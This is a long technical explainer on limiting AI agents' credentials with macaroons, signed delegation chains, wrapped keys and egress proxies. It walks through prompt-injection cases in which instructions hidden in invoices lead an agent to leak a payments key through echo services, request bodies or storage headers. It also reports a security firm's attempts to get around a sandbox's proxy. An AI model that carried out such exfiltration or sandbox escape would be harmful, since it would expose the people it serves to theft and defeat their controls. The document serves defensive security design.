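Checking a macaroon requires the root key, and anyone who has that key can issue macaroons with any rights. Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems*, demonstrated the danger with a simulated insurance claim. Like a macaroon, their design protected the authorization with an HMAC key, which several agents shared. In the simulation, a malicious hospital agent raised the maximum payment from €120 to €9,000. Because it knew the key, it could compute a valid HMAC for the new amount, and the altered claim passed the integrity, authorization and delegation checks.

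Fly.io has thousands of servers that need to check tokens but didn't want all of them to be able to issue tokens, so it split the checking. A small, isolated service holds the root keys and checks tags, while any server can check caveats because that requires no secret. *Operationalizing Macaroons*, written after about two years of running the system, describes the service as roughly 5,000 lines of code on separate hardware in the United States, Europe and Australia.

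The service consults a database for every token it checks, both to find the root key, which is different for each customer organization, and to see whether someone has revoked the token. Birgisson and colleagues suggest that an issuer could avoid the key lookup by encrypting the root key inside the macaroon's identifier. The service would still have to look up revocations, because the token itself doesn't show whether a user has since logged out. Revocation lists make up most of Fly.io's database, which is only a couple of dozen megabytes.

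Fly.io didn't want servers in Singapore to wait for a central service on another continent, and caching mostly solved this. Once a server has had one macaroon checked, it can check any narrower macaroon derived from it, because it can continue the chain from the tag it already has. More than 98% of checks never reach the central service. The servers poll for revocations and delete the affected entries from their caches. If a server loses contact for too long, it empties its whole cache and has to check macaroons with the central service again.

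Fly.io revokes a macaroon by putting its nonce on a list, which also cancels every token derived from it. This is simple, but if the shop used it to cut off a misbehaving sub-agent, it would also cut off the main agent, because both tokens begin with the same nonce. With a third-party caveat that points to a revocation service, the shop could cancel only the sub-agent's token, but this would require regular requests to that service.

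Fly.io's customers rarely narrow their own tokens, but its own software does so constantly. For example, it locks a token to the one machine that should use it, so a thief who copies the token can't use it anywhere else. This suggests that teams should build narrowing into their harness rather than rely on users to do it. Fly.io is satisfied with the token system and reports that its staff hadn't had to step in to fix it for over a year. This evidence comes from the company itself and concerns ordinary cloud software, not AI agents handing work to each other.

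### Chains of public-key signatures

Public-key signatures avoid the shared key. The signer uses a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key without being able to forge one. *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026) proposes a token format for agents that uses these signatures. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards. Niyikiza submitted it as an individual, and it is not a standard. Version 01, dated June 15, 2026, was still the latest in October and expires on December 17. Niyikiza's company, Tenuo, makes the reference implementation.

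Each token is a signed JWT that lists the tools its holder may use and limits their arguments. A "tool" can be any API operation. The main agent's token might include:

```json
{
  "type": "attenuating_agent_token",
  "tools": {
    "read_invoice": {
      "file": {
        "constraint_type": "one_of",
        "values": ["customer-a/invoices/2026-10.pdf",
                   "customer-a/invoices/2026-11.pdf"]
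      }
    },
    "refund": {
      "customer": { "constraint_type": "exact", "value": "customer-a" },
      "amount": { "constraint_type": "range", "min": 0, "max": 50 }
    }
  }
}
```

This format can express the $50 limit. The other basic constraints can exclude certain values, set rules for lists, allow any value or combine several constraints. None of them restricts a path to a folder, so this token has to name each invoice. The draft sketches a folder constraint as an example extension. It would resolve `..` in a path before comparing, so that `customer-a/invoices/../letters/` doesn't count as in the invoices folder. The macaroon in the earlier example could let such a path through unless the proxy resolves paths first.

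If a token limits any argument of a tool, the verifier requires every argument the token lists and rejects any others. If the refund tool also accepts a `currency`, an agent with the token above can't use that argument to refund 50 units of a more valuable currency.

#### How the verifier compares parent and child

To let the sub-agent read only the November invoice, the main agent's code writes a child token. It sets `file` to exactly `customer-a/invoices/2026-11.pdf` and leaves out `refund`. The verifier then applies three rules:

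- Every tool in the child must also appear in the parent.
- If the parent limits a tool's arguments, the child must limit exactly the same arguments.
- Each limit in the child must be at least as strict as the parent's.

A refund range of $0 to $20 therefore fits inside the parent's range, but $0 to $60 doesn't. A child can shorten a list of permitted files or replace it with one file from the list. The rule about arguments is needed because an extra limit can make a token unusable rather than narrower. If a child added a limit on `currency`, every call would have to include a currency, but the parent forbids that argument, so no call could satisfy both.

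The verifier also rejects any combination of constraints that the draft doesn't list as safe. For example, if a parent token allows every file except one and its child allows only one of those permitted files, the verifier rejects the child, even though it is narrower, because the draft doesn't list that pair. This makes the design less flexible but removes guesswork from verification. Niyikiza describes the comparison as the novel part of the design. Its formal verification is unfinished, but an automated search found no counterexample among cases with up to eight constraints and eight values.

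Besides checking that each agent properly passed the task to the next, a system must check that no agent added rights along the way. Donno and colleagues ran 15 attacks on their insurance system, and it stopped 14. The remaining attack, which tested a single component in isolation, added the right to approve reimbursements to the scope that the patient's agent passed to the hospital's. The component accepted the larger scope because it checked which agents were in the chain and in what order, but not whether the rights had grown.

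#### How the tokens link together

Every token contains its holder's public key. The main agent signs the child token with the private key that matches the public key in the parent token, and puts the sub-agent's public key in the child. The verifier starts with the issuer's public key and checks each signature in turn, down to the last token. The child also contains a hash of its parent. Without this hash, someone could take a child made for one task and attach it to a similar parent that the same agent held for another task.

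The issuer sets a maximum number of hand-offs, which later holders can lower but not raise. Each hand-off adds another agent whose choices the verifier has to trust, so an unlimited chain would be risky. If the limit is very low, agents that can't make a narrower token may share the broad one instead. A child token also can't expire later than its parent. The draft recommends that no token last more than 90 days but advises much shorter lifetimes in practice, with the last token in a chain lasting about as long as one call.

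The sub-agent must sign each call with its own private key to use the chain, so a thief who copies only the tokens can't use them.

This signature also has to stop a sub-agent from presenting its parent's token instead of its own. The sub-agent in the macaroon example can't do that because it never sees `s1`. On the OAuth working group's mailing list, Madden (2026) objected that a sub-agent with a public-key chain could, since it needs the complete parent token to prove that its own is valid. Niyikiza (2026) replied that it would also need the parent holder's private key. The protection therefore fails if the agents share a private key or can read each other's. Niyikiza agreed that the chains don't hide the parent token as macaroons do, and promised to add the comparison to the draft.

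Other drafts take a similar approach. Hassan's *An Attenuated Delegation Profile for Automated Agents* (2026) also has the verifier check every link in the chain. *Agent Delegation Chain* (September 2026) is meant to converge with Niyikiza's draft. An engineer who builds on any of them now can expect the format to change.

### Offline attenuation or token exchange?

The usual argument for offline attenuation is speed, since an exchange needs a round trip to the issuer at every hand-off. That delay matters less for agents than for most software, because the models are slow. *AIP*, whose chains also use public-key signatures, timed one agent passing a task to another. Creating, narrowing and checking the token took 2.35 milliseconds, while the two model calls took about 2,747. *AIP* didn't time an exchange, but one that took 100 milliseconds would have added less than 4% to the total time.

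Reliability is a better argument for offline attenuation. If the shop's authorization server goes down, an agent that depends on token exchange can't give its sub-agents narrower tokens, so it has to stop or share its own. With offline attenuation, an agent can keep working until its token expires, as long as the verifier is still running.

But with offline attenuation, the issuer doesn't know that the child tokens exist, whereas in an exchange it sees each request for a narrower token and can refuse. It also can't make an agent narrow anything. Niyikiza's draft allows a child token to have all of its parent's rights, and a misled agent could create one. The first token in the chain is the only firm limit, so the broker still has to make it narrow.

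Revocation is harder too. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) lists some remedies. Tokens can expire after about five minutes and be renewed often, or the verifier can ask an online service about each token or check every parent up the chain. All of these add delay. *AGENTCAP* (2026), a system for authorizing agents, checks for revocation at every link and never reuses an earlier result, whereas Fly.io reuses earlier results for nearly all of its checks and accepts a short lag. Niyikiza leaves revocation out of the draft and says that losing control over individual tokens is inherent in offline checking.

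The tokens also grow. A macaroon gains only the text of each new caveat, because the new tag replaces the old one. *AIP*'s chains grow by 340 to 380 bytes per hand-off and stay under 2.5 kilobytes after five hand-offs. Niyikiza's tokens are typically 1 to 4 kilobytes each, and the verifier needs every token in the chain. Even two can exceed the 4 to 8 kilobytes that many web servers accept in request headers, so the draft recommends sending them in the request body. Existing SDKs and command-line programs generally put the credential in a header, so an agent couldn't use them unchanged with a long chain.

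Like an exchanged token, a chain can't keep a running total. Hand-offs make this worse, because a main agent that may refund up to $50 could give ten sub-agents valid tokens for $50 each. *AIP* includes a budget in its tokens, but only as a limit on each token, and leaves tracking the total to other software.

The main practical obstacle is that the verifier must be able to interpret every restriction. It has to refuse a request if it doesn't recognize one, because skipping it would give the agent back a right that someone had deliberately removed. An agent therefore can't usefully add a caveat that the verifier isn't programmed to check. Macaroons have no standard list of caveats, and Madden's slides *Macaroons* (2024) give the lack of any standard as a reason not to use them. Fly.io wrote its own version partly because the common open-source one treats caveats as text with no fixed meaning.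 Madden's slides suggest a partial solution for OAuth systems, writing caveats with OAuth's own fields for scope, audience and expiry. A service that queries the authorization server about a token then gets an answer that reflects the caveats, but this again requires a round trip.

Most third-party APIs accept only their own tokens, and the shop's payments provider would reject a macaroon or a signed chain. So the proxy usually has to check the narrowed token itself, then make the call with a credential the provider accepts. To do this, it must translate between the token's restrictions and the actual request. If the token limits `amount` to 50, meaning dollars, and the payments API counts in cents, a proxy that compares the two numbers without converting them would refuse every refund above 50 cents. If the token instead gave the $50 limit as 5000 cents and the API counted in dollars, the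 same proxy would allow a refund of $5,000.

When the proxy both issues and checks the tokens, the root key never has to leave the proxy, so the main drawback of macaroons mostly disappears. The shop could then use macaroons and avoid managing a key pair for every agent. Public-key chains are worthwhile when one company's agent passes work to another company's agent and the verifier shouldn't hold the issuer's secret, the case Niyikiza designed them for.

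## How does a wrapped token stand in for the real credential?

The payments key can't be down-scoped, so the shop has to wrap it. Copying the key into the sandbox from a secrets manager doesn't help, because code the agent writes can still read it there, as OpenAI's *Sandbox security* warns. The wrapped token can be ciphertext the proxy decrypts, a reference it looks up, or a placeholder it finds and replaces.

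One request can show how these work. The agent wants to refund customer A's double charge of $45, and the payments API must eventually receive this:

```
POST /refunds HTTP/1.1
Host: api.payments.example
Authorization: Bearer PAYMENTS_KEY

{"customer": "customer-a", "amount": "45.00"}
```

### Ciphertext: Fly.io's Tokenizer

Fly.io released Tokenizer in 2023 to protect its own web application, which held credentials for other companies' services. *Tokenized Tokens*, the company's post about the project, explains why a secret store such as Vault wasn't enough. Most of these credentials are bearer tokens, so the application has to load them into memory to use them, and an attacker who takes over the application can load them too. Fly.io could have built a small trusted service for each outside API, but it would have needed many. Since almost every API takes its credential in an HTTP request,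 one proxy could replace all of those services.

An agent's sandbox has the same problem. In February, Willison (2026) described a sandbox for untrusted code and noted that its way of hiding keys resembles Tokenizer's. A Fly.io customer then proposed, in the forum post *Sprites + Tokenizer*, putting Tokenizer in front of sandboxed agents.

Tokenizer has a pair of keys. Anyone can encrypt a secret with the public key, but only the proxy has the private key that decrypts it. To wrap the payments key, the broker writes the key and the rules for its use into one document. The field names come from the project's README, *Tokenizer*:

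```json
{
  "inject_processor": { "token": "PAYMENTS_KEY" },
  "bearer_auth": { "digest": "HASH_OF_CLIENT_PASSWORD" },
  "allowed_hosts": ["api.payments.example"]
}
```

The first field tells the proxy to put the key in the `Authorization` header. The second contains a hash of a password that the caller must present, and the third names the only host that may receive the key. The broker encrypts the whole document and gives the agent the ciphertext and the password. The agent then sends its refund through the proxy:

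```
POST http://api.payments.example/refunds HTTP/1.1
Proxy-Tokenizer: CIPHERTEXT
Proxy-Authorization: Bearer CLIENT_PASSWORD

{"customer": "customer-a", "amount": "45.00"}
```

The proxy decrypts the document, hashes the password and compares the result with the stored hash, then checks the host. If both match, it replaces the two proxy headers with the real `Authorization` header and forwards the refund over an encrypted connection.

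The address begins with `http` because the proxy has to read the request to add the key. The connection between the agent and the proxy therefore needs its own protection, such as a private network.

The agent can't loosen the rules, because it can't decrypt the ciphertext and any change to the ciphertext makes decryption fail. It could encrypt a new document with looser rules, but it could only include a secret it already knows. Each request carries the rules, so the proxy only has to store its private key.

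### Reference: Curity's token vault

The agent can also hold a token that only identifies it, while the real credential stays in a vault. *The Token Vaulting Pattern for AI Agents*, by Curity, which sells identity software, describes giving the agent a short-lived token with few rights. The token is *opaque*, meaning it's a string with no readable content.

For the refund, the agent would send this token in the `Authorization` header to a gateway, which acts as the proxy. The gateway passes the token to the vault in a token exchange. The vault validates the token, checks its policy for this call and returns the payments key. The gateway then puts the key in the header and forwards the request, so the payments API receives the same request as before.

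This exchange takes in a weak token and returns a strong one, the opposite of exchanges that narrow a credential. The vault must accept exchanges only from the gateway, because if the agent could make the exchange itself, it would receive the payments key.

The vault can decide on each call separately. If the agent attempts a sensitive action that its token doesn't cover, the exchange fails and the gateway returns a link where the user can approve the action. Curity suggests a policy that lets an agent email the user's own team but nobody else. But the sample code determines the scope a call needs from the tool's name alone, so it would treat an email to a stranger the same as an email to a colleague.

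Curity's example covers calls to MCP servers, not direct API calls. *HTTP Egress Proxy*, from the access-control company Permit.io, describes a proxy that applies the same idea to ordinary web requests. The proxy identifies the agent by a token, checks the request against the API calls configured for that token, and adds the stored credential.

### Placeholder: a dummy string in the environment

A placeholder is a dummy string in the environment variable where an SDK or command-line program looks for its key. The program sends the placeholder as it would send the real key.

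The AI lab Nous Research uses placeholders for Hermes, its agent, which can run commands in a Docker container. Nous Research's *Egress credential-injection proxy (iron-proxy)* describes how an open-source proxy called iron-proxy keeps the keys for AI model providers out of that container. With the payments key instead, the refund would go through these steps:

1. The sandbox contains `PAYMENTS_API_KEY=proxy-token-4e81...`. The payments SDK puts this string in the `Authorization` header and starts an encrypted connection to `api.payments.example`.
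2. Another environment variable, `HTTPS_PROXY`, sends the connection to iron-proxy, which checks that the host is on its list.
3. iron-proxy creates a certificate for `api.payments.example`, signed by its own certificate authority. The shop has set up the sandbox to trust that authority, so the SDK accepts the certificate and the encrypted connection ends at the proxy.
4. iron-proxy reads the request, finds the placeholder and replaces it with the real key.
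5. It opens a second encrypted connection, to the payments API, and forwards the request.

Step 3 is essential because a proxy can't replace a string it can't read. NVIDIA's sandbox software for agents, OpenShell, can also pass encrypted traffic through without decrypting it, but then the API receives the placeholder, according to NVIDIA's *Manage Providers*. Some programs accept only one particular certificate for a site, so they reject the proxy's.

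The step also creates a new secret, the authority's signing key. Nous Research warns that the scheme fails if someone steals that key and redirects the sandbox's traffic, because the thief can then pose as any site. *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026), an open-source sandbox, limits this risk by creating a separate authority for each sandbox and restricting it to the hosts that may receive a secret.

Other companies offer built-in placeholders. With Managed Agents, Anthropic's service for running agents, the shop would store its key in a vault and name the vault when it starts a session. Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* explains that the sandbox gets an opaque placeholder, which Anthropic replaces with the real key when a request leaves the sandbox. Deno's sandbox, which Willison described, and OpenAI's *Shell*, a tool that gives models a terminal, work in much the same way.

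Docker's *Manage credentials* describes a different method for the services that its sandboxes support directly. The environment variable contains a *sentinel*, a fixed marker such as `proxy-managed`. The proxy overwrites the authentication header on every encrypted request to the service's domains, whatever the header contained. Any program in the sandbox can therefore use the real key without reading the variable. For other services, Docker generates a random placeholder and replaces only that string.

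The forms can also overlap. *Shared secret store and egress proxy*, part of the documentation for the open-source agent OpenClaw, describes placeholders that are ciphertext. The proxy still keeps a list of which placeholders each process may use and where the process may send them.

A wrapped token protects only the copy of the key that it replaces. If the shop also leaves the payments key in a configuration file, the agent can read it there. Ghosh's software searches the agent's working files for the secret before starting the sandbox, and doesn't start the sandbox if it finds the secret.

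### Binding the wrapped token to hosts

Suppose the shop had left `allowed_hosts` out of its ciphertext. Customer A could hide an instruction in an invoice for the agent to send a request through the proxy to customer A's server. The proxy would decrypt the payments key, add it to the request and send the request, key included, to that server.

An attacker can get the real key without running a server. Public echo services, which programmers use to test their code, send back whatever they receive. If the agent sends the wrapped token through the proxy to one of these services, the response contains the real key, and the agent can pass it on.

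OpenAI's documentation includes a harmless example of this. Its sample code binds a secret with the value `debug-secret-123` to httpbin.org, a service that echoes requests, then asks the model to call the service and report what comes back. The model will receive the secret unless OpenAI's proxy masks the response, so it would be risky to copy the example with a real key.

The remedy is to have the proxy insert each secret only into requests to hosts on that secret's list. Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, found that a vault with this rule leaked no secrets to three echo services. But the list is often optional. The first example in the *Tokenizer* README has none, and Anthropic strongly recommends one but also offers an unrestricted setting. OpenClaw is safer by default because it never inserts a secret that has no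 listed hosts.

Products also differ in how precisely the list must name the allowed hosts. Tokenizer accepts patterns that cover every subdomain of a site, and Docker accepts wildcards. OpenClaw and Ghosh require exact names. Exact names are safer, because a company may run an API on one subdomain and a forum or test server on another, and a wildcard would let the key go to both.

The proxy also has to check that it's talking to the host on the list, because the agent can write any name in a request. Ghosh's proxy looks up the host's address itself, requires the name in the encrypted connection to match the name in the request, and verifies the real server's certificate. Plain HTTP has no certificate to check, and anyone along the route could read the key, so Docker and OpenClaw don't insert secrets into unencrypted requests. Redirects could also carry a key away from an approved host. OpenClaw's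 proxy doesn't follow them, so the agent's program has to send a new request, which the proxy checks like any other.

Even an approved host may send the key back, for example in an error message that repeats the request's headers. OpenClaw doesn't prevent this. Docker's proxy searches the response for any custom secret it inserted, including in common encodings such as base64, and masks it. Ghosh's proxy does the same and keeps the masked text at its original length, so the response still matches its stated size.

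Both refuse partial responses, where a program asks for only some of the bytes, because an agent could otherwise fetch the key in two halves and neither half would match. Docker acknowledges that masking can't catch everything, since a service might split a secret across separate fields or transform it.

### Replacing only in headers

A host list doesn't protect a secret that the agent puts in the wrong part of a request to the right host. Suppose that a refund can include a note, which the payments provider prints on the customer's receipt. Customer A's invoice asks the agent to copy the value of `PAYMENTS_API_KEY` into the note. The agent sees only the placeholder, so this looks harmless:

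```
Authorization: Bearer proxy-token-4e81...

{"customer": "customer-a", "amount": "45.00",
 "note": "ref proxy-token-4e81..."}
```

If the proxy replaces the placeholder everywhere, the payments key appears in the note, and the provider emails it to customer A. If the proxy replaces it only in headers, customer A gets a useless string. The general reason, according to Anthropic, is that agents often build request bodies from the material they are working on, while most services read keys from a header.

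The safe setting isn't always the default. If the shop creates an Anthropic credential without choosing where the placeholder should be replaced, Anthropic replaces it in both headers and bodies. OpenClaw replaces it in headers, bodies and web addresses.

Allowing the proxy to replace the placeholder in any header can still expose the key, because some storage services let a program attach custom headers to a file and read them back later. An agent could put the placeholder in one of these headers, let the proxy replace it, and then read the key from the file's details. Docker therefore lets users choose which headers the proxy may change. Ghosh's software binds each secret to a single header and blocks any request it can read that has the placeholder elsewhere. Anthropic instead forwards a misplaced placeholder unchanged. This reveals no secret, but blocking the request would also alert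 the shop that something is wrong.

Some APIs require the proxy to replace the placeholder outside the request headers. Tavily, a search service, can take its key in the request body, so NVIDIA has to turn on body replacement for an agent that calls it this way. Google's Gemini API can take its key in the web address. In such cases, the proxy should replace the placeholder only in the field that holds the key. Putting the key in the wrong place usually breaks the call. Kenney and colleagues configured their vault to put a key in a header when the economic data service they were calling expected it in the address. The service rejected the request, but no key leaked.

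### Signatures, format checks and fresh tokens

Replacement works only if the program sends the key exactly as it received it. Anthropic lists three cases where this assumption fails.

#### Programs that sign their requests

Most AWS requests use the Signature Version 4 (SigV4) signing scheme. The program uses its secret key to compute an HMAC over the details of the request, then sends the result as a signature without sending the key. AWS has the same key, so it repeats the computation and compares the results. If the program signs with a placeholder key, the signature is wrong, and the proxy can't correct it by replacing text because the placeholder doesn't appear in the request.

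The solution is to sign inside the proxy, as NVIDIA's *AWS SigV4 Credential Signing* describes for OpenShell. The agent's AWS program signs the request as usual, but with placeholder credentials. The proxy removes that signature, signs the request again with the real keys and forwards it. The signature covers the AWS service and region, so the proxy needs both. OpenShell takes the service from the operator's settings and usually gets the region from the host name. Varlock's *AWS SigV4 Plugin*, for a similar proxy, reads both from the placeholder signature.

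Large uploads are harder to sign. When a signature covers a hash of the request's body, the proxy must read the entire body before signing. NVIDIA limits such requests to 10 MiB. For larger files, the proxy can sign the headers alone, which AWS permits for some services. It can't handle uploads that carry a separate signature for each chunk.

Tokenizer also has a SigV4 option, but its default setting preserves an old bug that swaps the region and the service, so new users have to turn that setting off. The version of iron-proxy that Hermes uses can't sign requests, and Nous Research warns that any AWS keys a user gives the container remain there as real credentials. iron-proxy has since added signing.

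#### Programs that check the key's format

Some programs won't start if the key has the wrong format, such as a missing prefix. The shop can choose a placeholder that passes the check. Docker has an experimental feature for this, which lets users set their own placeholder string. The string should still contain a long random part so that the proxy doesn't match ordinary text by accident.

A simple text search won't find the placeholder if the program encodes it before sending it. In HTTP Basic authentication, for example, the program joins a username and password and converts them to base64. OpenClaw's proxy decodes this header, replaces the placeholder and encodes the result again. It doesn't decode base64 anywhere else.

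#### APIs that return a new token

Many APIs require a program to exchange its long-lived secret for an access token, which it then uses for ordinary calls. Anthropic's proxy can protect the secret in the exchange request, but it doesn't change the response, so the new token arrives in the sandbox in plain text. An agent could then leak it like any other bearer token.

Anthropic advises customers to make the exchange themselves and store the resulting token in the vault. This works, but the customer has to repeat the exchange whenever the token expires.

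*Tokenizer* can intercept the response instead. For a GitHub App, the agent sends the wrapped signing key to GitHub through the proxy. The proxy signs the request, receives GitHub's installation token, encrypts that token with its own public key and gives the agent the ciphertext. The agent uses this wrapped token for its API calls and never sees the real one.

The proxy can also hide the whole exchange from the agent. According to iron-proxy's *Changelog*, the proxy can now obtain short-lived Google Cloud tokens itself and add them to matching requests, without needing a token from the agent. agentgateway's *Signed JWT (jwtSign)* describes how the gateway signs requests to APIs such as Snowflake's, which expect a freshly signed JWT on each call.

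OAuth gives the token to the program that started the sign-in, so Docker runs the sign-in outside the sandbox and gives the agent a sentinel instead. The author of a Docker add-on can switch this protection off, which lets the real token into the sandbox.

### How the three forms compare

| | Ciphertext | Reference | Placeholder |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the proxy or vault stores | Only the proxy's private key | The real credentials, policies and agents' tokens | The real credentials, with their placeholders or domains |
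| How to cancel one wrapped token | Revoke the real key, or make the proxy reject that client | Revoke the agent's token | Remove the placeholder or the stored credential |
| What a thief elsewhere gains | Use of the key, if the thief also has the client's password and can reach the proxy | Use of the key until the agent's token expires, if the thief can reach the gateway | Nothing, unless the thief can reach the proxy |
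| Which programs work | Those that can add proxy headers and send plain HTTP to the proxy | Those that can send the agent's token to the gateway | Most existing SDKs and command-line programs |

Ciphertext is simple to operate but hard to revoke. Tokenizer has no list of the ciphertexts in circulation, so the shop can't delete one. Revoking the payments key also cuts off every other program that uses it, and replacing the proxy's private key cancels every ciphertext. When the shop changes its payments key, it must also encrypt the new key and distribute the new ciphertext.

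With references and placeholders, the shop can change the real key without touching the sandbox. Anthropic checks its vaults periodically, so changes to a credential, or its deletion, take effect in running sessions. But if a Hermes user replaces all the placeholders, every running sandbox has to restart to receive the new ones. OpenClaw gives each command its own access to the proxy and withdraws it when the command ends, so a stolen placeholder soon stops working.

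The usefulness of a stolen wrapped token depends mostly on who can reach the proxy. In Tokenizer's basic setup, the client's password is in the same sandbox as the ciphertext, so anyone who copies one can copy the other. On its own platform, Fly.io suggests tying the ciphertext to a specific machine instead. Nous Research configures iron-proxy to accept connections only from the same computer, so a placeholder is useless to someone elsewhere on the network.

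The placeholder is usually the best choice for an agent that works through a shell, because the agent can use the provider's SDK unchanged. A reference suits a company that already has a gateway and wants to decide who may use the credential on each call. Ciphertext makes more sense when engineers control the client's code and don't want to protect another database of secrets.

### A hidden key keeps all its rights

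Neither these forms nor the rules about hosts and headers limit what the payments key can do. A request for a mistaken $4,500 refund goes to the right host with the placeholder in the right header, so the proxy inserts the real key.

Kenney and colleagues make the same point about their own product, a vault that adds credentials to agents' requests. They rated eight threats before and after using the vault, on a scale up to 25, relying on their own judgment rather than measurements. The rating for a secret pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, but the rating for a credential with too many rights fell only from 20 to 15.

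Some wrappers let the agent choose which of the credential's rights to use. For example, Tokenizer can wrap a Google service-account key that is allowed to act for many users in a company. According to its README, the caller can specify a different user or different scopes each time it requests a token. This is convenient for a trusted web application, but a misled agent could pick a more powerful user, within whatever limits Google enforces for that key.

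The proxy therefore still has to check the $50 refund limit before it inserts the key. Similarly, the gateway in *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system for authorizing agents' calls, replaces a named placeholder only after it has approved the call.

If a provider offers narrower credentials, the shop can wrap one of those instead of the full key. For example, NVIDIA's gateway can call AWS's AssumeRole and give the resulting temporary credentials to the proxy that signs requests. The agent never holds them, and the role's permissions limit what the agent can do through the proxy even if the proxy's rules have a gap.

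## How is every call made to pass through the proxy?

An agent that holds only a wrapped payments key has to use the proxy, because the payments API rejects the wrapped key. The storage provider, however, accepts the down-scoped storage token from any caller, so the agent's code can send it straight to the provider. The agent still can't read another customer's invoices that way, but the proxy can't log the call or apply its other rules, such as a limit on downloads.

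AWS has documented this gap in its own products. The MCP servers it runs for its cloud add a label to every request they pass on, so a company can write a policy that forbids deleting files through them. AWS warns that this policy doesn't stop an agent that also has a shell. The agent can run `aws s3 rm` with the same credentials, and the policy doesn't apply because the request reaches the storage service without the label. Even without an attacker, an agent whose tool call fails may try the command line next.

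The shop can force every call through the proxy by blocking the agent's other network routes, by giving the agent only tokens that work at the proxy, or by having the target API refuse calls that don't come from the proxy.

### Leaving the sandbox no other route

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs on a programmer's computer and can run its shell commands in a sandbox. On Linux, according to Anthropic, these commands run in a separate network namespace, an isolated network environment that in this case has no outside connection. On a Mac, the operating system by default blocks every connection except the one to the proxy. The proxy runs outside the sandbox. *Beyond permission prompts*, the Anthropic post that introduced the feature, describes the only way out as a Unix socket, a channel between programs on the same machine.

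Claude Code sets `HTTPS_PROXY` and similar environment variables so that programs can find the proxy, but the barrier doesn't depend on these variables. Programs such as curl and npm read them and can connect to any allowed host. Plain ssh and most database drivers ignore them and try to connect directly, which fails even for allowed hosts. An agent that deletes the variables therefore loses its connection. Without the barrier, any program that ignored the variables could bypass the proxy.

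Other sandboxes intercept traffic in the network itself. *How Auth Proxy secures network access for LangSmith agent sandboxes* (Loganathan, 2026) describes a proxy that programs don't have to be configured to use, because the company behind LangSmith controls the sandbox's network. This suits agents that install unfamiliar software, since more of it works without special settings.

This approach works only if the agent can't get around the barrier, and some ways around it have little to do with the network. For example, if a sandboxed command could edit a shell startup file, it could add code that later runs outside the sandbox. Anthropic therefore blocks writes to such files, even inside the agent's working directory. Access to Docker's control socket is also dangerous because it effectively gives a program control of the whole machine. On Linux, Claude Code needs an optional component to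 block Unix sockets such as this one.

The Claude Code sandbox also covers only shell commands. Local MCP servers, hooks (commands that Claude Code runs at set moments) and the built-in tool for fetching web pages all run outside it. If a command fails in the sandbox, Claude may retry it outside. The programmer normally has to approve the retry, but an existing rule that allows `curl *` automatically approves retries of `curl` commands. A company can turn these retries off, or put the whole Claude Code process in a container so that everything is behind one barrier.

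Closing the network also does not protect a token that has already left the sandbox, for example in a transcript. An attacker who finds the storage token there can use it from their own computer.

#### Managed Agents: separating the harness, sandbox and vault

Managed Agents originally kept the harness, the agent's code, the session log and the credentials in one container. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* explains that a prompt injection therefore only had to get Claude to read its own environment to steal the credentials. An attacker could then use them to start new, unrestricted sessions and give those sessions work.

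Anthropic separated the harness from the sandbox, which the harness now treats like any other tool, sending it an instruction and receiving text back. The session log is outside both, so if a harness crashes, another can continue from the last recorded event. A vault holds the OAuth tokens for outside services. When Claude calls an MCP tool, a dedicated proxy receives a token for the session, fetches the matching credential from the vault and makes the call, so not even the harness handles the credential. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* announced that vaults can also store the environment variables that command-line programs need. The placeholders are used for these variables.

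Anthropic considered giving the sandbox narrower tokens instead. It objected that this means assuming what Claude can't do with a limited token, and that Claude keeps getting smarter. That is a good reason not to rely on narrowing alone, but narrowing is still useful because hiding a key doesn't reduce its permissions.

A security company tested the service from inside in April, while it was in public beta. For Pluto Security's *Inside Claude Managed Agents* (2026), researchers allowed a sandbox to reach only `api.github.com` and then tried to get around the proxy:

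- They removed the proxy variables, but the sandbox had no DNS service to turn host names into addresses.
- They connected directly to a numeric address, and a firewall dropped the traffic.
- They pointed the variables at a proxy of their own, whose name the sandbox couldn't look up.
- They copied the sandbox's proxy token to another container, and Anthropic's proxy refused it.

The barrier held each time, but the list of allowed hosts included six that Anthropic had added and the researchers hadn't configured, including an outside error-reporting service and one of Anthropic's own test servers. Any program in the sandbox could read the full list in the proxy token, so a misled agent could learn where it could send data. Internet access was also unrestricted by default, so customers had to turn on the limits that the researchers tested.

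### Making the agent's token valid only at the proxy

The wrapped payments key already works this way, as does a macaroon that only the proxy can check. The agent can try any route, because the token works only at the proxy. This assumes the agent can't get a credential the target accepts.

That can fail if someone leaves a key in a configuration file. It can also fail on a cloud server, where programs can often get the server's own credentials from a special local address, `169.254.169.254`. An agent on that server could use those credentials to call the cloud's APIs directly. Pluto's researchers also tried this address and got no response, and Claude Code's proxy refuses host names that resolve only to it. The approach also leaves the rest of the internet open, so a misled agent could still upload customer A's invoices to a stranger's server.

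#### Audience binding in MCP

An MCP server is often a go-between of this kind, since it accepts a request from the agent and then calls another API. The protocol's revision of July 28, 2026 sets strict rules for the tokens involved. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) requires a client to name the server it wants to use, both when it asks for authorization and when it collects the token. If the shop ran an MCP server for invoices, the client would include this parameter (shown without web encoding):

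```
resource=https://invoices.shop.example/mcp
```

The authorization server then issues a token with that address as its audience, and the invoice server must reject tokens with any other audience. Dissanayaka explains in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (2026) that this prevents token redirect, which a malicious MCP server could otherwise attempt with any token a client sends it.

The revision also forbids *token passthrough*, in which a server forwards the client's token to another API. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* requires a server that calls an upstream API to use a separate token issued by that API's authorization server. The shop's invoice server would therefore check the agent's token, then use a different one to fetch the file from the storage provider.

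If the server forwarded the agent's token instead, the storage provider would have to accept that token, and the agent could then use it to call the provider directly. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* gives this as one reason for the ban on forwarding tokens, because the agent would escape any rate limits, request checks or monitoring on the server. It also warns that the provider's log could attribute requests to the wrong source, and that a thief could send a stolen token through a server that doesn't check it.

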